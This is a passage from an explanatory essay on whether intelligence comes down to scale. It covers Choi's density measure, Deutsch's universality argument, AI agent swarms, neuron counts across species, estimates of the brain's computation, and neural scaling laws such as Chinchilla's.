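C is the number of bits needed to describe the system, and N is the number of independent outputs it can produce, that is, outputs that don't help predict one another. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density, log₂ N / C, is 6.6/700, or about 0.01. Making the table larger lowers the density, because C grows in proportion to the number of answers while log₂ N hardly grows. Adding about 100 bits of rules for long multiplication raises the density. The resulting 800-bit system can multiply numbers of any length n, with a density of about 6.6n/800, which is 0.8 for hundred-digit numbers and rises further for longer ones.

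For Choi, a system knows a subject if its density grows without limit as the subject widens and its description stays the same length. Block's table fails badly, because even a version limited to conversations of 100 words, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would have 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. A circuit that adds two numbers also fails, though less badly. Its density stays constant, because adding numbers twice as long takes about twice as many components. On this definition, extra hardware that merely extends what a system covers does not make it more intelligent, and neither does a faster clock, which leaves both N and C unchanged.

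Choi's definition distinguishes memorising from generalising well, but it isn't a satisfactory measure of intelligence because it ignores time. A few pages of code can specify a program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation. By Choi's criterion this program knows chess, even though it would need longer than the lifetime of the stars to make its first move. Aaronson's emphasis on efficiency avoids this problem because he counts time as a resource. Density also favours narrow systems. A pocket calculator would score higher than a human brain on arithmetic, because the brain's description includes everything else it can do. Choi accepts that breadth lowers a system's score, but this means that density cannot rank minds by general intelligence.

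### Whether minds differ only in speed and memory

The physicist David Deutsch would deny that Bostrom's third kind of superintelligence is possible. His argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) goes roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer can run any program and imitate any physical process, given enough time and memory.
2. A human brain, with pen and paper for extra memory, is a universal computer.
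3. Understanding something means creating an explanation of it, and people can create explanations of anything that has one.
4. Any other mind can therefore surpass ours only in speed and memory, and we can increase both with machines.

Deutsch thinks dogs lack the program for creating explanations, so he would agree with Vinge about them. His claim applies to minds that have this program.

Most scientists accept the first step, although the physicist Roger Penrose has suggested, as Genewein and colleagues note, that consciousness may involve physics that no computer can imitate. The second step is true in the sense that a person with enough time could carry out any program by hand. But a language model with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations for each word or piece of a word, which would take a person more than 6,000 years at one operation a second.

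The bigger difficulty is getting from the second step to the third. Searle's man can follow the rulebook perfectly and still know no Chinese. Similarly, someone who worked through the program of a far cleverer mind would be acting as its hardware and might understand none of its thoughts. Deutsch therefore needs a separate reason to believe that people can explain everything. He argues that any limit would be arbitrary, and that people have already explained things, such as how stars shine, that were of no use to their ancestors. These arguments are suggestive, but they are not a proof like Turing's. People may be unable to discover some explanations because they can't keep enough of the problem in mind at once.

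Even if he is right about this as well, two minds with identical hardware could achieve very different amounts in a lifetime. Imagine two people who each perform one simple step a second and want to multiply two 20-digit numbers. One uses long multiplication and finishes in well under an hour. The other uses repeated addition, which takes up to three trillion years. Both methods are correct, so universality doesn't distinguish between them.

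Deutsch could reply that the second person is free to learn long multiplication, which is true if somebody has already invented it. But inventing good methods is a large part of what we mean by intelligence, and one mind might need a week to find a method that another would not find in a million years. Even if we call this a difference in speed, it does not come from the processor. Deutsch's argument therefore gives the scaling account a fairly weak result. Enough speed and memory would eventually let a mind like ours understand whatever a cleverer one does, but when time is limited, the program matters as well.

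### A million copies

Vinge guessed that a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a society of highly competent parts. If so, a large enough collective might achieve what speeding up a single mind cannot. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) likewise expect the next leap in intelligence to be plural and social, and reject the idea of a single enormous mind.

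Genewein and colleagues agree that running more copies of a system does not make any one of them more intelligent. But they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would amount to superintelligence. To count as superintelligent, a system has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. AI collectives would have some advantages over human organisations. A copy comes with everything the original has learned, so nobody has to train it. An AI chief executive could also talk to every employee directly, which would remove the need for many layers of management.

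Human groups do well partly because their members work in parallel and partly because they differ from one another. Copies of one mind can certainly work in parallel. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how far a group made from one language model can also benefit from differences among its members, and that the gains in today's AI collectives often come from parallel work rather than specialisation.

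How much copying a model helps depends on whether its answers can be checked. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and a computer can check the answer. A hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of including a success, and a thousand make one almost certain. If nothing can check the answer, the copies have to vote. When each is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 101 copies is right about 98% of the time. When each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, which is much worse than a single copy. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, adding copies doesn't help.

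The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that grouping AI agents mostly adds speed. On his reading of the experiments, a group's ability to solve harder problems grows at best with the logarithm of the number of agents, so each tenfold increase adds the same small improvement, and the ability may stop growing altogether. He concedes that there are few experiments with large teams and that better ones could change his mind. Alan Chan and colleagues, however, assume in a 2026 model of AI research that doubling the research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

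The results so far mostly support him. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 improved most between one agent and ten, and much less beyond that. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

OpenAI's best-known swarm of agents is a similar case. In September 2026, the company announced that about 10,000 agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in 88 hours. A single agent would have needed roughly a century to do the same amount of work. But Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. He gave the swarm less than 10% of the credit and the underlying model most of it.

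Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has estimated how much faster such swarms work than a single copy. Economists often assume that N workers make progress N^λ times as fast as one, where λ is 1 if they never get in each other's way. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for human teams. If this held for a million copies, they would work between 1,000 and 16,000 times as fast as one, but would use between 60 and 1,000 times as much computation as a single copy doing the whole job.

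Comparisons between teams and single agents are often unfair because the teams use more compute. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* cites an internal Anthropic test in which a team outperformed a single Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, by 90.2%. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that when researchers gave both sides the same amount of compute, a single agent almost always matched or beat five kinds of team on two tests of multi-step reasoning. The researchers attribute this to information that can get lost whenever one agent hands its work to another. Teams did better when the text was badly corrupted, and they helped weaker models more. The study used four models that are no longer the strongest, and it did not cover jobs that involve using tools. Its result is still compatible with the second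 premise, because extra compute can improve the answers even if dividing it among several agents does not.

There is also some evidence against Naam. Understanding AI describes a paper from Microsoft Research and Berkeley in which teams of agents scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only a team finished. This may be because a model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, so a long job could be too much for one agent but manageable when split among several. If the result holds up more widely, copying a system can add abilities as well as speed.

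A task divides well among agents when they can work on its parts separately and check results along the way. Searching a billion numbers for a counterexample is ideal, because no part of the search depends on another. A proof in which each step builds on the last is much harder to divide. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, no number of copies can finish it more than ten times as fast as one copy could. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out this limit in 1967.

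Software comes in between. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, asked a swarm of AI agents to rebuild a widely used database program from its 835-page manual. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that the new version of the swarm, in which some agents divided up the work and others wrote the code, passed every test. The manual must have helped, since it specified how the program should behave. An earlier version of the swarm got stuck because agents kept making conflicting changes. Sometimes two of them unknowingly built the same thing in different ways. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Cursor's Wilson Lin admits that a web browser built by an earlier swarm fell far short of polished software.

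AI research is the most important case, because agents that speed it up could build a more intelligent model without becoming more intelligent themselves. Many experiments can run at the same time, but some need the results of earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasters therefore need to know how much research effort people or machines can use at once, not only how much they can produce. Brown thinks swarms could make AI research three times faster, but he does not expect them to make it a hundred times faster any time soon.

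## Does brain size explain intelligence?

Nobody can speed up a dog's brain, but evolution has produced brains of very different sizes. The second premise of the scaling account roughly predicts that species whose brains do more processing should be more intelligent. If weight measures processing, the prediction fails, because a human brain weighs about 1.5 kg, while an African elephant's weighs over 4 kg and a fin whale's about 7 kg. Supporters of the premise usually answer that one should count neurons instead of weighing brains.

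### Counting neurons

For years the usual estimate for the human brain was 100 billion neurons, though no clear study supported it. In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced a practical way to count them. They grind brain tissue in detergent, which destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei whole, and shake the liquid until the nuclei spread evenly. They count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope and scale the count to the full volume. To find what fraction came from neurons, they add a glowing antibody that attaches to a protein in the nuclei of neurons.

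In 2009 Herculano-Houzel's group reported an average of 86 billion neurons in the human brain. About 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that is heavily involved in reasoning, planning and language. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, a compact structure at the back of the head best known for coordinating movement.

Goriely (2024) points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the average of 86 billion neurons comes from only four men. With so few brains, the true average for men could plausibly lie between 73 and 99 billion. Lent's group later counted the neurons in five elderly women's brains and got an average of 67 billion, and nobody has a clear explanation for the difference. Among the women, the lightest brain had about 72 billion neurons and the heaviest about 63 billion. Comparisons between species can still be valid despite errors of this size,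 because neuron counts often differ several-fold from one species to another.

Herculano-Houzel's main claim is that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. In most mammals, larger brains have larger and more widely spaced neurons, so the number of neurons grows much more slowly than brain weight. In primates, neurons stay small as brains grow. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas by which doubling the weight of a primate's brain nearly doubles its cortical neurons, while doubling the weight of a hoofed mammal's brain increases them by only about half. A baboon therefore has more cortical neurons than a giraffe, whose brain is over four times as heavy.

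| Animal | Brain weight (g) | Cortical neurons (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6–7 |
| African elephant | 4,420 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 |
| Baboon | 152 | 2.9 |
| Giraffe | 700 | 1.7 |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 |

*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, from the same group, reports that the human brain follows all the rules that hold for other primates and is remarkable only in its total number of neurons. If anything, it has slightly fewer cortical neurons than the 24.5 billion that the primate formula predicts for a brain of its weight. This is about the best support anatomy could give the scaling account, because it suggests that humans differ from other apes by having more of a standard component. However, counting nuclei in a detergent solution doesn't show how the neurons were connected, so it can't rule out an important difference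 in wiring.

### Elephants, whales and crows

Humans don't have the most neurons of any animal. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as a human brain has. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, and the elephant has about 45.

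The extra neurons may control the trunk, which has around 90,000 bundles of muscle. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* adds that African elephants, which can pinch things with the tip of the trunk, have a relatively larger cerebellum than Asian elephants, which wrap the trunk around things. If this is right, an elephant might do more neural processing than a person but use most of it to move its trunk.

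The pilot whale, a large dolphin, is a harder case because its neurons seem to be in the right place, the cortex. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* reports that ten long-finned pilot whales had an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. This is almost twice the human estimate from the same kind of method, stereology, in which researchers count cells at sample points in thin slices and extrapolate to the whole.

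Avelino-de-Souza and her colleagues, including Herculano-Houzel, think stereology has greatly exaggerated neuron counts for whales. They applied the detergent method to half the brain of one minke whale and doubled the result, which gave 3.2 billion cortical neurons. An earlier study using stereology had estimated 12.8 billion for the species. Their formula for hoofed mammals, the whales' nearest relatives, predicts 2.9 billion for a brain of that weight, close to their count. The same formula predicts about 3 billion for a short-finned pilot whale.

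Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame the earlier figure on poor sampling, since that study counted at most 215 neurons per brain. This explanation seems incomplete. Counting 215 neurons at random would typically produce an error of about 7%, but the two results differ by a factor of four. The counts for all ten pilot whales were also above 29 billion, whereas random errors would fall on both sides of the truth. One of the methods must be systematically wrong for whales. The new count is probably nearer the truth, because the two methods roughly agree about the other cells in the minke whale's cortex and because Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues sampled the whole half-brain. But it comes from a single animal, and the figure of 3 billion for pilot whales is a prediction.

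Crows and parrots are intelligent but have very small brains. *Bird brains* describes a study by Olkowicz and colleagues, who found that parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, but its pallium, which corresponds roughly to the mammalian cortex, contains about 1.2 billion neurons.

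*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) reports how eight young hand-reared ravens did on tests adapted from ones that other researchers had given chimpanzees and orangutans. The ravens did about as well as the adult apes on tests of quantity, cause and effect, communication, learning from others and understanding what others see or intend.

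Ravens help to show why neuron count is a better measure than brain weight, but they also create a problem for it. A chimpanzee has at least five times as many cortical neurons as a raven has in its pallium, yet chimpanzees did little better than ravens on most of these tests. Macaques and baboons have fewer than half as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, but Pika and colleagues mention that they do roughly as well as great apes on the original tests. The tests may be too easy to reveal the difference. If they aren't, neurons beyond the first billion or two don't help much with tasks of this kind.

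### Whether cortical neurons are the right unit

Researchers have changed how they measure brains in ways that remove one counterexample after another. Counting neurons instead of grams removes the giraffe, and leaving out the cerebellum removes the elephant. Some researchers now prefer to count only neurons in association areas, the parts of the cortex that combine information from several senses. If researchers try enough measures, one is bound to rank humans first, so that ranking alone is weak evidence that the measure explains intelligence.

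The neuron count has, however, had some success with animals whose neurons nobody had yet counted. According to *Bird brains*, Kabadayi and colleagues suggested that neuron numbers might explain why some small-brained birds do so well, and counts by Olkowicz and colleagues then supported the idea. Before counting any whale neurons, Herculano-Houzel's group also predicted that whales would have only a few billion in the cortex.

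The whale count supports a rule for estimating the number of neurons from brain weight, but it does not test the link between neurons and intelligence. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues infer from their count that whales' abilities should fall between those of monkeys and great apes. Checking this would require measuring those abilities separately, and there is little solid behavioural evidence comparing whales with apes. Birds provide a more direct test. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that birds with more neurons in the pallium invent more new behaviours, but so do birds with larger brains, in absolute terms or relative to their bodies. These measures tend to rise together, so the finding does not show that the number of neurons matters more than brain size.

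Neurons also differ between species. Those in a minke whale's cortex have fewer branches and fewer sites for incoming connections than those in a giraffe's, and they may use much of their energy to keep the brain warm. A neuron count is only a proxy for processing, which also depends on the connections between neurons and how often signals pass through them.

The number of cortical neurons is still the best single anatomical guide to intelligence across mammals, and it wasn't merely chosen afterwards to fit the data. But excluding the cerebellum means accepting an important point made by those who explain intelligence by structure. If 251 billion cerebellar neurons can be nearly irrelevant to intelligence because of their location and connections, the amount of processing matters only in a brain with the right organisation.

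### Brain volume and test scores in people

People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. The first study to use brain scans reported a correlation of 0.51, but most later ones found much weaker correlations. A 2015 analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 120 samples and found a correlation of 0.24, which means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variance in scores (0.24 squared).

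The estimate depends partly on which studies are included. When Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates reanalysed only the healthy adults, they got 0.31, and they argued that the best tests would give about 0.40. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, responded by running the analysis in many different ways on data from more than 26,000 people. They again arrived at 0.24, with results ranging from 0.10 to 0.37, and found signs that selective publication had inflated even this estimate. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites a correlation of 0.276 among 18,426 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. This figure comes from a single sample, so it doesn't depend on a choice between studies.

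A correlation of 0.24 means that someone one standard deviation above average in brain volume, or very roughly 10% above it, scores about 3.6 IQ points higher than average. People vary little in brain size compared with the differences between species, so a weak correlation among people is compatible with a large effect across species. But if every further 10% added 3.6 points, tripling a brain from chimpanzee size to human size would add only about 40, and the difference between chimpanzees and people is surely greater than that. (Nothing really justifies extending the line so far.)

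The correlation also doesn't show that the extra volume causes the higher scores. Good health in childhood could increase both. On average, men have considerably larger brains than women but about the same intelligence, which suggests that other features of the brain can make up for a difference in volume.

### Greater capacity or shared culture

The psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), give the most developed argument that human intelligence is a matter of quantity. By information capacity they mean how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They think that a genetic increase in this capacity produced language, mathematics, complex tools and our understanding of other minds, without a special adaptation for each. Their theory makes three predictions:

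1. Other animals should partly succeed at supposedly human tasks.
2. Species should differ on simple tests of learning and memory that have nothing to do with those tasks.
3. A small increase in capacity should sometimes produce a new kind of ability.

Two findings bear on the first prediction. Chimpanzees that have learned a symbol for a relation, such as "same", can recognise that two pairs of objects share it. A bonobo that learned to communicate with symbols could tell "put some water in the coke" from "put the coke in the water", but had trouble with requests to hand over two things at once, which put more strain on memory.

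In one test, an animal finds food by choosing the odd one out of three objects. Chimpanzees needed about 2,200 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys about 3,500, while cats and raccoons still did no better than chance after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed about 200. It is hard to see how an instinct for grammar or for inferring what others think would help with this task.

For the third, Cantlon and Piantadosi used a program that looks for the shortest rule able to produce a sequence. A learner who sees only AB or ABA can't tell that AB will repeat, but ABAB shows the pattern. In their model, sequences of up to four or five symbols generally have no rule shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner with a memory that small could only memorise them. With slightly more memory, it can start finding rules and applying them to new cases.

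This shows convincingly that a difference in degree can become a difference in kind. The exact threshold depends on which operations the program starts with, much as a Legg-Hutter score depends on the choice of programming language. The theory is also hard to refute. "Partial success" rules out very little, and because nobody has a good way to measure capacity directly, one can attribute almost any failure to a lack of it, a difficulty that Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge. They make no claim about differences between people, so the low correlation with brain volume doesn't count against their theory.

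Michael Tomasello and Joseph Henrich explain human intelligence mainly by culture. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) summarises Henrich's view that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities across generations. The abstract of *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023), an academic paper that takes the same view, denies that human intelligence comes from "raw computational capacities". Henrich often cites European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior after eating a plant called nardoo, which local people knew how to prepare safely. The explorers' brains were as large as anyone's, but they could not work out the preparation themselves.

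Tomasello puts more weight on what children need to absorb a culture, such as the ability and wish to share attention and goals with others. To test this, he, Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). The physical tasks included tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing tools, and the social tasks included copying a solution, understanding a pointing gesture and seeing what someone was trying to do. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds.

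| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33–36% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well overall on the physical tasks, although each group did better on some of them. Chimpanzees, for example, were better at using a stick to reach a reward. On the social tasks, the children scored about twice as high as either ape. The physical results are awkward for the second premise. A child of two and a half has a brain more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's and already has nearly all the neurons it will ever have, yet the children did no better overall on these tasks.

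The experiment has weaknesses. The experimenters were human, so the apes, unlike the children, had to interpret the gestures of another species. The children had also been using language for about a year. Cantlon and Piantadosi think that children begin to pull away from apes at around three, when their capacity has grown enough for more complex rules, in which case Herrmann and colleagues tested them slightly too early. They also argue that learning from others takes more capacity than learning alone, because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. If so, the social advantage might itself result from capacity.

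The odd-one-out results are hard to explain by social factors alone, even if language and coaching helped the children somewhat, and the equal scores on physical tasks are hard to explain by capacity alone. Both explanations may well be true, since a larger memory makes culture easier to learn and is more useful in a richer culture. Culture still requires processing, because earlier generations had to do the thinking that people now inherit. But that inheritance makes a person's brain size a poor measure of the processing behind their abilities.

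### How much computing a brain does

A neuron count is less useful for AI forecasting than an estimate of the brain's computation in FLOP. In 1998 Moravec returned to the problem with a method based on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion operations a second to match the retina's detection of edges and movement. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, so he multiplied by that ratio to get roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second for the whole brain. This assumes that all nervous tissue does about as much computation per gram as the retina, which would also mean that an elephant's brain, at about three times the weight of ours, does three times as much.

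Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk. One starts from synapses, the connections between neurons:

- The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
- Each receives a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second in all.
- Imitating the effect of one signal takes perhaps 1 to 100 FLOP.

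The total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. Carlsmith also considered how much computing power it takes to imitate parts of the brain and how much computation physics allows on the brain's power supply of about 20 watts. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. The estimate leaves open whether anyone can write that software.

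Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used these figures in 2020 to forecast when AI might transform the economy. She assumed that a sufficiently capable system would need roughly ten times the brain's computation each second. She then made several estimates of the compute needed to train it. The lowest was the computation a brain performs in a human lifetime (about 10²⁴ FLOP), and the highest was that performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history (about 10⁴¹ FLOP). Her middle estimates, which she trusted more, were based on how much data a neural network of that size would probably need. She projected how fast algorithms would improve, hardware would get cheaper and spending would grow to estimate when somebody could afford the training.

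Her median date was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. The lowest and highest anchors were 17 orders of magnitude apart, so the result depended heavily on how much weight she gave to each. The brain supplied a scale for the forecast, but the result depended mostly on assumptions about machine learning. Forecasters now rely more on trends in what models can do, such as their time horizons, which they can track without knowing how much a brain computes.

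### A human lifetime and a training run

If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, it performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years, or about 950 million seconds. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, which is about 500 times as much.

If both figures are right, a lifetime's worth of compute combined with the learning methods of 2025 was clearly not enough for human-level general intelligence. Grok 4, which used 500 lifetimes' worth, solved only about 16% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a version of the abstract visual test on which ordinary people average around 60%. Newer models do better.

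The comparison does not show that the brain is 500 times as efficient, because the ratio depends on the estimate of the brain's computation. The training run used as much computation as 50,000 lifetimes at Carlsmith's lower figure of 10¹³ FLOP a second, five lifetimes at 10¹⁷, and a two-thousandth of a lifetime at 10²¹. The ratio also covers only training. A model with 100 billion parameters producing 50 words a second performs about 10¹³ FLOP a second, a hundredth of the central estimate for the brain. Finally, the ratio does not account for how much experience people and models learn from, which differs enormously.

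It is also unclear what to count on the human side. A 30-year-old has learned from other people's discoveries as well as her own. More than 100 billion people have ever lived, and if each had computed for 30 years, their total would be about 10³⁵ FLOP, 200 million times the training run's. But a language model trained on their writing also learns many of the same discoveries. Adding the computation of our evolutionary ancestors would bring the human total to Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP, although most of that kept animals alive and very little of it went toward improving brains.

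## What scaling laws measure

The brains of different species differ in much more than size, but researchers can train the same neural network design at many sizes and on different amounts of data, then measure each version's error. A scaling law is a curve fitted to these results that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the compute used to train it.

A language model's error measures how badly the model predicts text. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, and 1/100 gives 4.6. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text.

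### From Baidu to Chinchilla

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments at the Chinese company Baidu that used about 50 years' worth of processor time to train networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four fields, the error followed a power law, so each doubling of the training data reduced the error by the same proportion. The exponent, which sets how steeply the error falls, was usually between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes about seven times as much data with an exponent of 0.35, and about 20,000 times as much with 0.07. Better network designs lowered the error at every data size but did not make it fall more steeply.

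*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) found that, in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, loss fell as a power law as parameters, data and compute increased. Doubling the parameters reduced the loss by 5 percent as long as there was enough data. The network's shape hardly mattered when the number of parameters was fixed. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. This is good evidence for the scaling account, at least within one family of designs.

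Kaplan and colleagues also advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model's parameters as training goes on. Hoffmann's group attributed the earlier advice partly to Kaplan's group using a schedule of the same length for these adjustments in every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have.

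Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training used as much compute as that of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on much less data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests, and scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge.

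Developers now often deliberately depart from this advice. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the smallest Llama 3 model had about 1,875 training tokens for each parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. Training a small model for so long is an inefficient way to lower its loss, but the trained model takes little compute to run.

### A hundred times the compute

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with this formula:

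L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the lowest loss any model could reach, and it is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be certain which word follows "My favourite colour is". The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

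For a model of Chinchilla's size, the parameter term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the loss is about 0.25 above the floor. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, or 6 × 10²³ FLOP in all. Using ten times the parameters and data therefore requires a hundred times the compute. This reduces the two terms to 0.038 and 0.086, which halves the loss above the floor.

The total loss falls by only 6%, from 1.94 to 1.81. This means the model's typical probability for the correct token rises from about 14% to 16%, and even a perfect predictor would reach only 18%. Under the formula, compute is not enough by itself. Without more data, the data term would stay at 0.163, and even an infinitely large model would remove only a third of the error above the floor.

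The published coefficients turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a chart. They found that the program fitting the curve had stopped too early, and that rounding the exponents had made matters worse. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Repeating the example with both sets of coefficients gives:

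| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Chinchilla's error above the floor | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| The same with 100 times the compute | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Fraction remaining | 50% | 44% |

Both versions imply that a hundredfold increase in compute removes about half the error above the floor. But the original version predicts a loss of 1.814 for the larger model, slightly below the corrected floor of 1.817. Under the corrected version, no amount of compute would reach that loss. Nobody has observed the floor directly, so estimates of how close a model is to perfect prediction depend on extrapolating the curve.

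The three-term formula is itself only an approximation. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a revised formula that mostly makes smaller errors on the same training runs.

### Why the error follows a power law

Kaplan and colleagues compared their findings to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to its molecules. They had no equivalent of the molecular theory that explains why the gas law holds. Researchers have since proposed several theories of why scaling laws hold, but disagree about what determines the exponent.

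*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) explains the scaling law by the number of ways the data can vary. Photographs of a ball on a plain background might vary in only three ways (the ball's horizontal position, vertical position and size), even though each photograph has a million pixels. If the data vary in d ways, one can think of them as filling a d-dimensional space. The network divides this space into small regions and fits a simple function to each.

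In d dimensions, halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many regions, and so about 2^d times as many parameters. Since the network's functions are made of straight pieces, halving the width cuts the gap between each piece and the true curve to a quarter, and the squared gap to a sixteenth. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters halves the loss when there are four dimensions, but with 40 dimensions, halving the loss takes about a thousand times as many parameters.

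The theory worked well in experiments where Sharma and Kaplan generated the data and could choose its dimension, d. For language, the measured exponent implies about 53 dimensions, but their direct estimate was at least 90. The theory allows for such a gap because data with a simple enough structure can be easier to learn than its dimension suggests. Allowing for this gap makes the theory less useful for predicting the exponent for language.

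In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose instead that a network learns separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. If the k-th most common skill is useful in a fraction of cases proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then after the network learns the first n skills, the rest contribute an error proportional to 1/n^α. If every skill also takes the same number of parameters, the error falls as N^(−α), where N is the total number of parameters. For example, if usefulness falls as 1/k², doubling the parameters halves the remaining error. In this model, the exponent depends on how quickly skills become rarer in the data.

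They tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each task quite suddenly, but averaging over all 500 produced a smooth curve. The pattern was less clear in real language models, where the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than at one. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

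*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examines how networks store information. A network represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is its width, and one can picture a feature of the text as a direction in m-dimensional space. Only m directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but many more can be nearly so. A model can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, though they interfere with one another somewhat. The average interference is proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width halves this part of the error.

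Liu and colleagues built a toy network in which they could control how tightly features were packed. When the packing was tight, the loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the network's width, for many different distributions of features, although very uneven distributions changed the exponent. With loose packing, the network kept the common features and dropped the rare ones, so the exponent depended on how often each feature occurred, as in the theory of Michaud and colleagues. Features were tightly packed in four families of real language models, and the loss fell as m^(−0.91), close to the predicted 1/m. The exponent for parameters is smaller because the number of parameters grows much faster than the width.

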